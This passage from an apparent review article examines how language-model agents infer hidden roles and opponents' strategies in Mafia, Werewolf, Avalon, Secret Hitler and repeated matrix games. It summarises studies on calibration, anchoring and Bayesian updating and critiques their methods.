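| | DeepSeek, Russian | DeepSeek, second batch | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 30 | 10 | 74 |
| "Unknown" during introductions | 91.6% | 75.1% | 97.6% |
| Recall of Mafia players in round 2 | 62.5% | 65.4% | 30.1% |
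| Number of confident guesses | 722 | 743 | 8,714 |
| Their average confidence | 89.6% | 85.6% | 86.5% |
| Their accuracy | 61.4% | 57.7% | 49.0% |
| Predicted suspicion ÷ reported suspicion | 2.63 | 1.53 | 1.62 |

Two details weaken this finding slightly. A guess counts as wrong if it names the wrong role, even if the agent has only mistaken a doctor for a villager, who is on the same side. Each agent also answers again after every message, so one persistent mistake can be counted many times. The 722 confident guesses come from only 22 games and amount to far fewer independent tests. Still, the gap of 28 to 38 points in all three batches is too large for either detail to explain.

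The last row of the table covers whether agents think others suspect them. Across 5,301 pairs of reports from the Russian games, agents predicted 1,105 times that the other agent suspected them, but the other agent reported suspecting them only 420 times. Part of the excess may arise because an agent counted as suspecting a player only if it called that player Mafia with a confidence of at least 50. An agent that had doubts but answered "Unknown" did not count.

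The agents usually voted for the player they said they suspected most. In the Russian games, 176 of 204 votes (86%) went to the player the voter had just ranked as most suspicious, compared with 23.5% expected from random choice. GPT-4o-mini's votes matched its rankings in 452 of 456 cases (99%), but the second DeepSeek batch matched in only 28 of 47 (60%).

One recorded game shows how quickly talk can shift a group's suspicions. After the first night, three of the six surviving agents ranked Alex as most suspicious, two ranked Gray and one ranked Casey. Logan, a Mafia player, then criticized Gray's reading of the night's events, and four agents ranked Gray first. After Finley, also Mafia, spoke, the number rose to five. Gray then received five votes and was eliminated.

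After two messages from the Mafia, Bailey, one of the agents that switched, moved Gray to the top of its ranking. In its separate report on roles, Bailey still called Gray a villager, and its confidence in that role fell only from 80 to 75. Whether the messages reversed Bailey's belief or barely changed it depends on which of the two measures is used.

### What one accusation does to an observer

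*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures such movements on a larger scale, using 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. The messages came from 200 seven-player games of Werewolf, played by open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Each game had two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 read the daytime discussions and marked suspicions, which raise the possibility that a player is a wolf, and accusations, which say so outright. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of the messages and agreed with Claude on 144.

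The researchers then tested 29 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Some were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. For each message, the model took the place of a surviving village-side player and read everything that player had seen so far. It then rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). In a second prompt, the researchers repeated the history, added the message and the model's two ratings, and asked how much each rating should change, again from −3 to +3.

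Before reading the message, the models could already partly tell wolves from villagers. Models of up to 4 billion parameters rated true wolves 0.80 points higher than villagers on average, and those above 10 billion rated them about 1.3 points higher.

The message then made them more suspicious of its target. An outright accusation added 0.98 points when the accuser was on the village side and 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. Softer suspicions added 0.49 and 0.30, respectively. These averages include both accusers the model had earlier rated −3 or −2 ("trusted") and those it had rated +2 or +3 ("distrusted"), so the next table separates them.

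| Models | Accuser's true side | Shift when trusted | Shift when neutral | Shift when distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 open-weight configurations | Village | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| All 40 open-weight configurations | Wolf | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Those of 30 billion parameters or more | Village | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Those of 30 billion parameters or more | Wolf | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
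| Six closed models | Village | 0.63 | 0.35 | −0.46 |
| Six closed models | Wolf | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.62 |

Accusations from a trusted player shifted the open-weight models' suspicions by about the same amount whether the accuser was a villager or a wolf (0.94 and 0.96). Whether the accusation was true also made almost no difference. Larger models did better only against accusers they already distrusted.

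Yang and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with six closed models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Before the message, these models separated wolves from villagers by 2.01 points, a much wider gap than the open-weight models showed. Overall, an accusation by a wolf made them slightly less suspicious of its target (−0.13), while one by a villager made them more suspicious (0.52). But when they trusted the wolf, its accusation still made them more suspicious of the target, if anything by more than an accusation from a trusted villager did. A strong model already suspects the clumsier wolves, so the wolves it still trusts are the ones that have deceived it best.

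### What a Bayesian observer would do

Yang and colleagues conclude that open-weight models cannot yet reliably combine what an accuser says with how far to trust the accuser. Accusations from trusted wolves and trusted villagers shifted the observer's suspicions equally, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion because the observer cannot see the accuser's role. If a wolf and a villager have behaved alike, earned the same trust and now make the same sort of accusation, the observer has the same evidence about both, so any consistent way of updating would produce equal shifts. The shifts should differ only if something in the wolf's message revealed its role. Any mistake came earlier, when the observer decided to trust a wolf, and even that may have been reasonable given the evidence.

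Trust itself should matter a great deal, though, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose it is the first day and the wolves killed a villager in the night. The observer faces five other players, two of them wolves. Call the probability that the accuser is a wolf *a*. If the accuser is a wolf, one of the other four is too, so the target is a wolf with probability 1/4. If the accuser is not, two of the other four are, and the probability is 1/2. Before the accusation, then,

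P(target is a wolf) = (1 − a) × 0.5 + a × 0.25

The next step requires knowing how often accusations are right. Yang and colleagues report average shifts for true accusations, for false ones and for both together, and those averages fit together only if roughly 65% of the messages from village-side accusers pointed at a wolf. For wolves, who seldom turn on each other, the figure is roughly 10%. If both sides accuse equally often, the probability after the accusation is

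P(target is a wolf | accusation) = (1 − a) × 0.65 + a × 0.10

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves a change of 0.15 × (1 − 2a).

| Probability that the accuser is a wolf | Suspicion of target before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.595 | +0.12 |
| 0.4 (the starting odds) | 0.40 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.09 |

An accusation from a probable wolf should lower suspicion of its target, because wolves mostly accuse villagers. The closed models responded this way. The open-weight models of 30 billion parameters or more hardly changed their suspicion of the target when they distrusted the accuser, which is too small a response but not an absurd one. Models of up to 4 billion parameters became more suspicious of the target even when they distrusted the accuser, by 0.37 points for villagers and 0.30 for wolves. In this example, no value of *a* above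 one half would justify that increase.

It is harder to say whether the shifts were the right size, because a point on the seven-level scale doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. In the calculation, an accuser the observer knows nothing about should shift suspicion a quarter as far as a trusted one, but neutral accusers shifted the open-weight models' suspicions more than half as far. The models may give too much weight to players they know little about, although "neutral" covers ratings from −1 to +1 and many of the messages came later in the game, when the odds were different.

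The calculation also overstates how much evidence an accusation provides. Apart from the seer, and to some extent the doctor, village-side players have seen nothing that the observer hasn't. If a villager accuses someone because of a contradiction in yesterday's discussion that the observer also noticed, the accusation adds little. An observer that counts the same argument each time somebody repeats it will become far too confident. That might explain some of the overconfidence in the Mafia games, but nobody has tested it.

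Accusations also improved the accuser's own standing. After an outright accusation, the open-weight models moved their rating of the accuser towards the village side by 0.51 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.34 if a wolf. Some of this is justified, because a villager's accusation is more likely than a wolf's to target a wolf. An accusation is therefore evidence of good faith if the target already looks guilty, and evidence against it if the target looks innocent. The larger open-weight models showed a trace of this reasoning. When they were neutral about a village-side accuser, the accuser gained 0.76 points if the target was a wolf and 0.45 if not. But among the smallest models, even distrusted accusers gained, by 0.97 points for villagers and 0.56 for wolves, so a suspected wolf could look more innocent simply by accusing someone.

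All of these shifts come from a prompt that showed the model its own earlier ratings, which may have anchored its new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they included the ratings so that the model would focus on the new message instead of reconsidering the whole game. Leaving out the earlier ratings would avoid the anchoring, but the effect of a single message would then have to be large enough to distinguish from random variation between answers.

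An anchor would normally make the shifts too small. The second prompt may also have made them too large, because asking a model how far its belief moves right after it reads an accusation could suggest that the belief should move. Still, "no change" was the most common answer in every size group, at 33% to 45%. Running the same two prompts on messages that accuse nobody would show how much of the movement comes from the question.

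### Suspicion of statements instead of players

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had agents judge whether individual statements were deceptive in 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. After every statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and each listener gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

Treated as probabilities, the listeners' suspicion scores were less accurate than a constant guess. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.26 to 0.29 across roles. An agent that always answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and one that always answered 0.694, the share of statements that speakers labelled deceptive, would have scored 0.21. The listeners ranked statements slightly better than chance. Given one deceptive and one honest statement, they found the deceptive one more suspicious 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

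The labels may be partly at fault. Villagers, who have little to hide, labeled 107 of their own 150 statements (71%) as deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76%. One category of deception was leaving out relevant information, which almost any short statement does. A listener who sensibly trusts an ordinary cautious remark loses points if the speaker labeled it deceptive.

The paper's figures also conflict. In the abstract, Agarwal and colleagues report 7,320 statements and say werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns. In the results section, they report 324 analysed statements, with werewolves deceptive in most of theirs. They do not name the model that played. The results are best taken as a rough impression of one unknown system in 2025.

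*AVCORP* (November 2026) is a collection of games of Avalon, in which players choose teams for a series of quests and a secret minority tries to make the quests fail. The collection is meant to connect what players say with their reasons for saying it, which a simple "deceptive" label leaves out.

Over the course of WOLF's games, average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62%, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that longer interaction helps agents tell liars from honest players. Another of their tables makes that doubtful, because at the end of the game villagers suspected werewolves less on average (46.0%) than they suspected the seer (53.7%) and the doctor (51.7%), who are on the villagers' side.

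These running scores are not quite the agents' own beliefs either. After each statement the software computes

new score = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × old score

so once a player has made three more statements, an earlier rating counts for about 2% of the total. Such a short memory would suit a partner who keeps changing, but roles are fixed. By the fourth day the formula has nearly erased a contradiction from the first, even if the model remembers it perfectly well.

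Listeners' suspicion of the seer averaged 57.2% before the seer announced what they had learned and 48.5% afterwards. A seer has good reason to wait, since the werewolves would like to kill them, but until the announcement, a seer who is being evasive can sound much like a werewolf.

### When suspicious behaviour has a second explanation

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) builds this ambiguity into the rules by adding a Jester, who belongs to neither side and wins only if the others vote them out. The Jester therefore tries to look like a werewolf. The ten players are six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. Voting out a werewolf brings the villagers closer to winning, but voting out the Jester makes everyone else lose immediately.

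Mittal ran 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, using a modified version of the WOLF software. Average suspicion was about 0.65 to 0.81 for both werewolves and the Jester, and 0.22 to 0.51 for villagers and doctors. The agents could thus tell who was being deceptive much better than the agents in the original WOLF experiment could, but their suspicion did not distinguish werewolves from the Jester.

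When GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3.1 was at least 95% confident that a statement was deceptive, the speaker had also labeled it deceptive at least 99% of the time. These labels matched the roles much more closely here, since villagers marked no more than 7% of their statements deceptive in any round and werewolves marked nearly all of theirs. The result is consistent with the Mafia agents' poor accuracy on confident guesses, because those agents had to name a role, which takes more than detecting a lie. Observers were also too suspicious of villagers, flagging their statements as deceptive 8 to 21 percentage points more often than the villagers did themselves.

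A careful villager in this game should split its suspicion. It sees two werewolves, one Jester and six allies among the nine others. Suppose that werewolves and Jesters act suspiciously 80% of the time and everyone else 20%. For a player who has just acted suspiciously, the probabilities are

P(werewolf) = (2 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2) = 1.6 / 3.6 ≈ 0.44

P(Jester) = 0.8 / 3.6 ≈ 0.22

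and 0.33 for an ally. More suspicious behaviour raises the first two together, and the odds between them stay at two to one. Only evidence that the two roles produce at different rates can separate them, such as a player who seems to want to be caught.

The calculation is different for a werewolf, because it knows its partner and the only other deceiver is the Jester. Under the same assumptions, a suspicious player who is not its partner is the Jester with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 7 × 0.2), or 36%. Voting for that player risks losing the game immediately. In 60% to 70% of the games with GPT-4.1, werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day, although their instructions included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester. Nobody asked them for probabilities before the vote, so they may have missed this possibility or noticed it and ignored it.

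Mittal tested whether the conversation revealed the Jester by having DeepSeek-V3.1 read transcripts of 54 finished games and name the roles. The model identified villagers 83.5% of the time and the Jester 25.1% of the time. Mittal compares the Jester result with the 25% expected from guessing among four roles at random, and concludes that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes a Jester from a werewolf.

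That benchmark is questionable. A judge who guessed in proportion to the number of players in each role would identify the Jester only about one time in ten, while one who could pick out all three deceivers but not tell them apart would be right one time in three. The result is consistent with a judge that knew a fair amount about who was deceptive but very little about which deceiver had which role. Another reader might still find clues that this judge missed.

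Higher suspicion of the Jester on the first day often went with a Jester win. With Llama-3.3-70B, when the Jester could learn from earlier games, first-day suspicion averaged 0.78 in games the Jester won and 0.69 in games it lost. Mittal suggests that the group anchors on its first impression. But with DeepSeek-V3.1 under the same conditions, suspicion was slightly lower in wins (0.64) than in losses (0.66). Also, a Jester who looks guilty enough on the first day wins that day, so those games can't show whether the group would have changed its mind after seeing later evidence.

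The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. In a separate comparison with GPT-4.1, villagers won about 35% of games with a Jester and all 11 games in which another villager took the Jester's place. Mittal attributes the drop to a failure to reason about a third party's motives, which surely explains some of it. But even a perfect reasoner would win less often with a Jester in the game, because the Jester makes the evidence worse. Comparing win rates cannot separate the effect of the harder problem from that of weaker reasoning. The 11 wins also don't show that the villagers' beliefs were calibrated in the simpler game, because a villager who is 60% sure of a werewolf casts the same vote as one who is 99% sure.

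### What votes and victories can add

The largest experiment of this kind, *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), includes no stated beliefs. It reduces Mafia to four players and a single day. During the night, the one Mafia player always kills a villager, and the detective always learns who the Mafia player is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. If the detective reveals what they learned, the remaining villager has to choose between two players who contradict each other.

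Over 14,000 games with ten models, villagers run on Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7% of the time, while those run on Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. In one game, the detective named the Mafia player in its first message and explained how it knew. The villager run on Claude Sonnet 4 found the early announcement risky but compelling and said it was leaning towards believing the detective, but then voted against the detective.

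An error rate near 50% shows that the model was failing to use the evidence, but not whether it was unsure or confidently wrong. The error rate also depends on the other players' skill. Llama 3.1 8B, playing the detective, never revealed its role in 69.9% of games, which left the villager with almost no evidence. The paper also reports a Brier score of 0.0073, but this measures the accuracy of Costa and Vicente's formula for predicting how often each combination of models wins, not the calibration of the agents' beliefs.

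Two smaller results are more informative about updating. Detectives won 71.7% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall, and Mafia players gained about 6 points from speaking last. This may reflect a bias towards recent messages, though the last speaker also has the advantage of answering everyone without facing a reply. The players' names are a cleaner test, because the software assigned roles to them at random. Players called Bob won 56.0% of their games and players called Diana 53.8%. The difference is small, but rational updating could not produce it, because a name is no evidence of a player's role.

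*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared agents' votes with those of expert human players in Secret Hitler, a game in which a liberal majority and a hidden fascist minority elect governments together. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the experts 59.7% of the time, while simple rule-based programs agreed 86.7%. These programs state no beliefs and cannot converse, so a model's fluency in discussing suspicions is a poor guide to how well it will vote on them.

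Human games also let researchers test whether models' hidden roles are harder to detect than people's. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o agents and 28 played by humans, and asked it to name the two Mafia players in each. It read each game several times, each time with one more day of play included.

| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
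|---|---|---|
| Found at least one Mafia player | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| The same by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Found both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| The same by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that the models deceive better than humans. The first row is based on 111 readings of model games and 87 of human games. Even if all of these were independent, the 6-point gap would be smaller than its standard error of about 7, and they are not independent because the same game appears up to four times.

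The GPT-4o transcripts were also much longer, with about 269 messages per game averaging 110 words, compared with about 73 messages averaging 6 words in human games. The length may have made detection harder, or the detector may have had more information about how humans lie in such games than about how models do.

The detector did better with more evidence. In the GPT-4o games, it found at least one Mafia player 31% of the time after the first day, which is below chance, and 69% after the third. In the human games, the rate rose from 46% to 74%. Kao and colleagues did not ask the detector how confident it was, so its calibration could have worsened even as its accuracy improved, if its confidence grew faster than its accuracy.

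## Repeated games: how beliefs about an opponent's strategy change over many rounds

In a repeated matrix game, an agent must infer its opponent's hidden strategy mainly from the opponent's moves each round, whereas in hidden-role games it mostly has to judge what other players say. Experimenters can write the opponent's strategy themselves, so they can often calculate how much each move should change an observer's belief.

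Early work examined only the moves agents made. In 2023, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 on the Battle of the Sexes, a game where two players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. A fair solution is to take turns choosing each player's preferred option. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option even when its partner alternated, including under other prompts and payoffs.

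GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or recognized it and failed to use it. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, note that in this line of experiments, coordination could improve when a model first had to predict its partner's move, which favours the second explanation. GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again after a single defection is ambiguous in the same way, and only measuring the model's beliefs can resolve either case.

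### Inferring a fixed strategy

Sobotka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B a payoff matrix and a record of up to 30 rounds. The opponent chose move A or B with fixed probabilities, regardless of earlier rounds. In the main test of strategy inference, software generated both players' past moves, so the models had no influence on the history they read.

The decoded beliefs were closer to the opponent's true probabilities than the stated ones. They were also more accurate about the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card in a simplified poker game, and which player didn't know the secret word in the word game The Chameleon. They were not more accurate about the secret word itself. The researchers had no trained classifier for the word and used a cruder method, which compared the model's activations with its internal representation of each candidate word.

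Estimating how often an opponent plays A is mostly counting. The researchers also set a harder task, deciding which of two types the opponent was, and made it progressively more difficult.

| Version | What the prompt says about each type | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One step | How often it plays A | Count the A's and find the closer type |
| Two steps | How often it plays A in red rounds and in blue rounds | Count separately for each colour, then compare both counts |
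| Three steps | Its payoff matrix | Work out each type's equilibrium strategy, count the A's, then compare |

With one step, the beliefs decoded from the larger models identified the type in more than 75% of games, compared with 50% for guessing. With two steps, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it stayed flat or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. The accuracy of stated beliefs also declined.

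Part of the drop in accuracy at three steps may come from weaker evidence. In the sample prompt for the one-step version, one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. After 15 rounds, a perfect reasoner would name the right type in 92% of games. In the sample prompt for the three-step version, the payoffs imply that the types play A 50.5% and 70% of the time, which makes them harder to tell apart. A perfect reasoner would then be right in only 78% of games. Two sample prompts can't establish the average for each version, but the gap between them is a reason to report accuracy alongside what a perfect reasoner would score.

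Weak evidence probably doesn't explain the drop in performance from one step to two. The second colour adds another pair of strategies, which gives the types another chance to differ clearly. In the sample prompt, one type plays A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%. Sobotka and colleagues let GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason in writing before stating a belief, and both did better with two steps than with one. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, did worse with two. The difficulty therefore seems to be chaining the steps without writing them down.

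Presenting the matrix games as decisions by a company's chief executive did not change the overall pattern. The pattern also did not depend on chatbot training, since Qwen3 models without that training showed it too.

### Updates that become too small

In the one-step version, the prompt gives the probability that each type plays each move, so Bayes' rule determines how much each move should change the agent's belief. With the sample prompt's figures, each A should add 0.81 to the log odds of the second type, and each B should subtract 0.67. As with the promises, these amounts stay the same throughout the game.

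Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' updates with these correct updates over 800 games, using the Coherence Coefficient (the correlation between the two). In the early rounds, decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated beliefs did. The correlation for decoded beliefs had fallen below half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in the poker game and the Chameleon. The updates also shrank. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was close to 1 in the early rounds, meaning the updates were about the right size, but it later fell below 1.

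One possible explanation is that the model tracks the share of A's but not the number of moves behind it. Suppose the opponent has played A in 6 of 10 rounds. A Bayesian who started at 50% would be 90% sure of the second type. After 24 A's in 40 rounds, the share is the same, but the Bayesian would be more than 99.9% sure. An agent that tracked only the share would give the same probability both times. Each new move also changes the share by less than the one before, so the agent's updates would shrink as the game went on, much as they did in the experiment.

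The classifier could have produced some of the decline if it was less accurate on the models' later activations. It can't explain all of it, because the coherence of stated beliefs, which are measured without the classifier, also fell. Stated beliefs also became less coherent over 500 games in GPT-5 (released in August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), though more slowly in the first two. The researchers could test these three models only through stated beliefs.

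These results are good evidence that the models anchor late in a game, staying too close to the beliefs they already hold. They aren't evidence that first impressions are too strong, since the earliest updates were about the right size. The harm from small late updates depends on the opponent. If its strategy is fixed, later moves mostly confirm what the agent already thinks, so small updates leave it less sure than it should be. If the opponent changes its strategy, the agent will be slow to notice, but this experiment didn't test that because its opponents never changed strategy.

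Another result seems more relevant to first impressions. Sobotka and colleagues trained classifiers to recover each of the opponent's past moves from Llama 3.1 70B's activations in round 15. The first and latest moves were the easiest to recover, with the classifiers needing only about 20 passes through the training data, and those in the middle were the hardest. The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and defecting in between. That is plausible, but how easily a move can be recovered measures how clearly the model stores it, which may differ from how much the move affects the model's belief about the opponent. Rearranging the same moves and checking whether the belief changed would be a more direct test.

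The experiment does not establish whether the agents' beliefs began to flip-flop. Flip-flopping could lower the correlation, but so can shrinking updates. Suppose an agent's updates contain random errors half as large as the typical correct update. With a slope of 1, the correlation is 0.89. If the slope drops to 0.25 and the errors stay the same size, the correlation halves to 0.45, although the beliefs are no more erratic than before. Applying Augenblick and Rabin's movement test to the same beliefs would help separate the two explanations.

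### When an agent's own moves create the evidence

In a real repeated game, an agent's moves affect what it sees next. Das and Dube studied this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five strategies. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model saw only the latest ten. The researchers cut off its written reasoning after every sentence, asked it a multiple-choice question about the opponent's strategy, and recorded the probability of each answer. This let them track the model's belief within a single round as well as across rounds.

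Within a round, beliefs about simple opponents settled early. The typical belief stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, compared with 88% against tit for tat, which copies the model's last move. Almost half of the tit-for-tat rounds ended with the wrong belief, although in 94.6% of those the model had favoured the right one at some earlier point.

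Working through the history can give a model good reason to change its mind, even if this may look like flip-flopping because no new move arrives while it is thinking. But a model that keeps switching between a few options over many sentences will often land on the right one by chance. It would help to know how often the model gave wrong answers before reaching a right one.

Across rounds, the model's errors resembled anchoring. As a game went on, the model expressed confusion less often and grew more confident, whether it was right or wrong. Das and Dube conclude that it rarely recovered once it had settled on a wrong belief. Against the opponent that always cooperated, however, the model often made mistakes early but had corrected them by rounds 11 to 20.

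Tit for tat is harder to identify because a model's wrong belief can lead to evidence that seems to confirm it. If the model defects, tit for tat defects in the next round. After ten rounds of mutual defection, every opponent move the model can see is one a permanent defector would also have made. Suspecting a permanent defector is reasonable given that evidence, but the model's own defections made the two strategies look alike.

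An agent stuck in mutual defection can cooperate for a few rounds to test whether its opponent will reciprocate. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, suppose ten rounds remain and both players have been defecting. Against a permanent defector, cooperating for two rounds and then giving up would lose 2 points. Against tit for tat, cooperating for all ten rounds would gain 17 points compared with continued defection. If these are the only two possibilities, the test is worth trying when the agent thinks the chance of facing tit for tat is above about 11%. An agent that wrongly puts that chance near zero will keep defecting and never get the evidence that could correct its belief.

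### Opponents that learn

The opponents described so far follow fixed rules, but Xie and colleagues used opponents that learn about the model while it plays. In their version of hide-and-seek, both players choose one of two options at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. A live match lasts 50 rounds.

The simplest learning opponent estimates how likely the model is to choose each option. A more advanced one assumes that the model learns the same way, and the most advanced one in the main tests considers both kinds of player. Three non-recursive opponents served as controls, including one that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss (win-stay/lose-shift).

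Because the researchers know the learning rules, they can score the model's *payoff*, *forecasts* and *belief reports* separately. Payoff measures how well the model plays. A forecast is the probability it gives to the opponent's next move. A belief report is its estimate of what the opponent expects the model to do, and the right answer changes from round to round.

Larger models did not reliably play better. Against the most advanced of these opponents, Qwen2.5 3B lost an average of 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72B version lost 13.0 and 16.1. A model choosing at random would have broken even on average. The 72B model's 13-point loss as seeker means it won only 37% of rounds, so the opponent predicted its choices much better than it predicted the opponent's.

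The researchers also asked models to name the opponent's strategy and predict its next move before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's payoff as hider by 9.0 points per match (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1), but its gain as seeker was too small to distinguish from chance. Against the win-stay/lose-shift opponent, the same format lowered Qwen2.5 32B's payoff by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider, although differences between the experimental runs make that comparison less reliable. Prompting for a prediction may therefore have helped GPT-4 coordinate, but it doesn't help in every case.

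Xie and colleagues used recorded ten-round histories to collect GPT-5.4's forecasts and belief reports, so that its answers couldn't affect later moves. The table gives average squared errors (lower is better). The two history-only rows come from the same 24 matches, but the first and last rows come from smaller, separate experiments, so each result should be compared with the benchmark beside it.

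| What GPT-5.4 received | What it had to estimate | Result | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent's exact rules and starting point, plus each new pair of moves | Next move | Within 0.001 of the true probability at 52 of 54 points (96.3%) | – |
| History only | Next move | Error 0.059 | 0.019 for a predictor trained on such opponents |
| History only | What the opponent expected | Error 0.0272 | 0.0126 for always answering 50% |
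| History and what the opponent really expected | Next move | Error 0.015 | 0.043 when given its own belief report instead |

GPT-5.4 could therefore do the calculations when it had the rules. It could also use a correct belief. With the opponent's true expectation in the prompt, it chose the better option in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 when it had its own report. Expectations taken from unrelated histories led to worse choices than the true ones, so the content of the belief mattered, not just its presence in the prompt.

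GPT-5.4 had much more trouble working out that belief from the moves. Its error of 0.0272 corresponds to a typical miss of about 16 percentage points, while the constant guess typically missed by 11. The constant guess did well because the opponents' expectations were never far from 50% on average. A model can recognize which way an expectation has moved and still have a larger error than the constant guess. If the opponent gives option 1 a 60% probability, a report of 85% is on the right side of 50% but is further off than a report of 50%.

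Some of GPT-5.4's error was unavoidable because it had not been told what kind of opponent it faced. It had to work out both how the opponent learned and what the opponent had learned. The trained predictor's results show that the histories contained more information about the next move than GPT-5.4 extracted, but the predictor had already learned from many similar opponents. In a small pilot, asking the model for more deeply nested beliefs or showing it its earlier answers did not consistently improve its forecasts.

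### How an agent can play well without tracking beliefs

In hide-and-seek, as in a Werewolf vote, the best choice depends only on which possibility is more likely. If the opponent has a 55% chance of choosing option 1, a seeker that estimates 51% and one that estimates 99% will both choose option 1 and earn the same.

An agent can also learn a useful habit instead of a belief. In one role, Qwen2.5 72B earned 48 of a possible 50 points against the win-stay/lose-shift opponent but lost heavily to opponents that learned. A player can beat win-stay/lose-shift by reacting to the last result, without considering what the opponent expects. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on good moves, which raised its payoffs against the most advanced opponent in both roles. In separate tests on recorded histories, the trained model's forecasts and belief reports were both still worse than always answering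 50%. The forecasts had an error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50%.

Sometimes one move is good against any opponent. When an opponent moved at random, Das and Dube's model identified it correctly only 26% of the time, but gave the best move an average probability of 87%. That move was to defect, which the model already preferred when unsure.

The three-step test by Sobotka and colleagues may be another example. When they gave the models the payoffs in all three versions and asked for a move, Llama 3.1 70B chose a best response 94% of the time in the three-step version, where its beliefs about the opponent's type were least accurate. The researchers suggest that the model chose its moves directly from the payoffs and history without first identifying the type. A simpler possibility is that a best response was easy to choose. When an opponent in a zero-sum game mixes its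 moves in equilibrium proportions, the other player earns the same from either reply. In the sample prompt, the model would earn about 6.4 points per round against an opponent of the first type, whether it chose A or B. If both replies count as best responses, a model would score 100% against this type without any information about the opponent.

### Evidence of good opponent modelling

Two studies from 2026 give more encouraging evidence that models can learn about opponents. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three Claude Sonnet 4 agents played Texas Hold'em in 20 sessions of 100 hands each. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes in a file between hands. They started by giving opponents labels such as "aggressive player", usually within the first seven hands. By hands 8 to 15, their notes included conditional predictions, such as what an opponent's check after an earlier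 bet implied about its cards. In some later notes, an agent considered how its opponents saw it.

Lin and Hou found no such opponent models in the sessions without memory, and they conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for agents to form them. The comparison can't establish this, because they looked for the models in agents' notes and didn't allow the agents without memory to write any. Those agents may have formed impressions they couldn't record.

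The notes were also not very accurate. The researchers checked 56 labels against play, and 31 (55.4%) had the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. Stronger labels tended to go to players who differed more from the table average (a correlation of 0.36), so the agents had noticed some real differences. But all three players were copies of the same model, so there were few lasting differences to find.

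A well-calibrated agent would have been slower to label anyone. The players raised before the first shared cards on about a quarter of hands. A player who raises that often will, by chance, raise on at least three of its first seven hands 24% of the time, which could easily be mistaken for aggression. After agents wrote a label, their play changed about twice as much as the play of agents without memory changed at arbitrary points, although the result was not significant in every test. If the labels caused those changes, the agents were adjusting their play in response to little more than noise.

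Rock-paper-scissors provides better evidence of skill. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss 120B in 300-round games against 15 programs, and compared their results with those of 411 people who had played the same programs. Some programs followed a simple rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous move. Others looked for patterns in their opponent's play and tried to exploit them.

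Both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. Against the rule-following programs, people eventually reached similar win rates. The models also did well against two complicated programs that people could not beat more often than chance. Neither people nor models could exploit the most complicated program. The win rate of gpt-oss 120B fell as games went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it struggled to use the lengthening history. This decline resembles the loss of coherence in the smaller gpt-oss 20B, but a win rate is only indirect evidence about belief.

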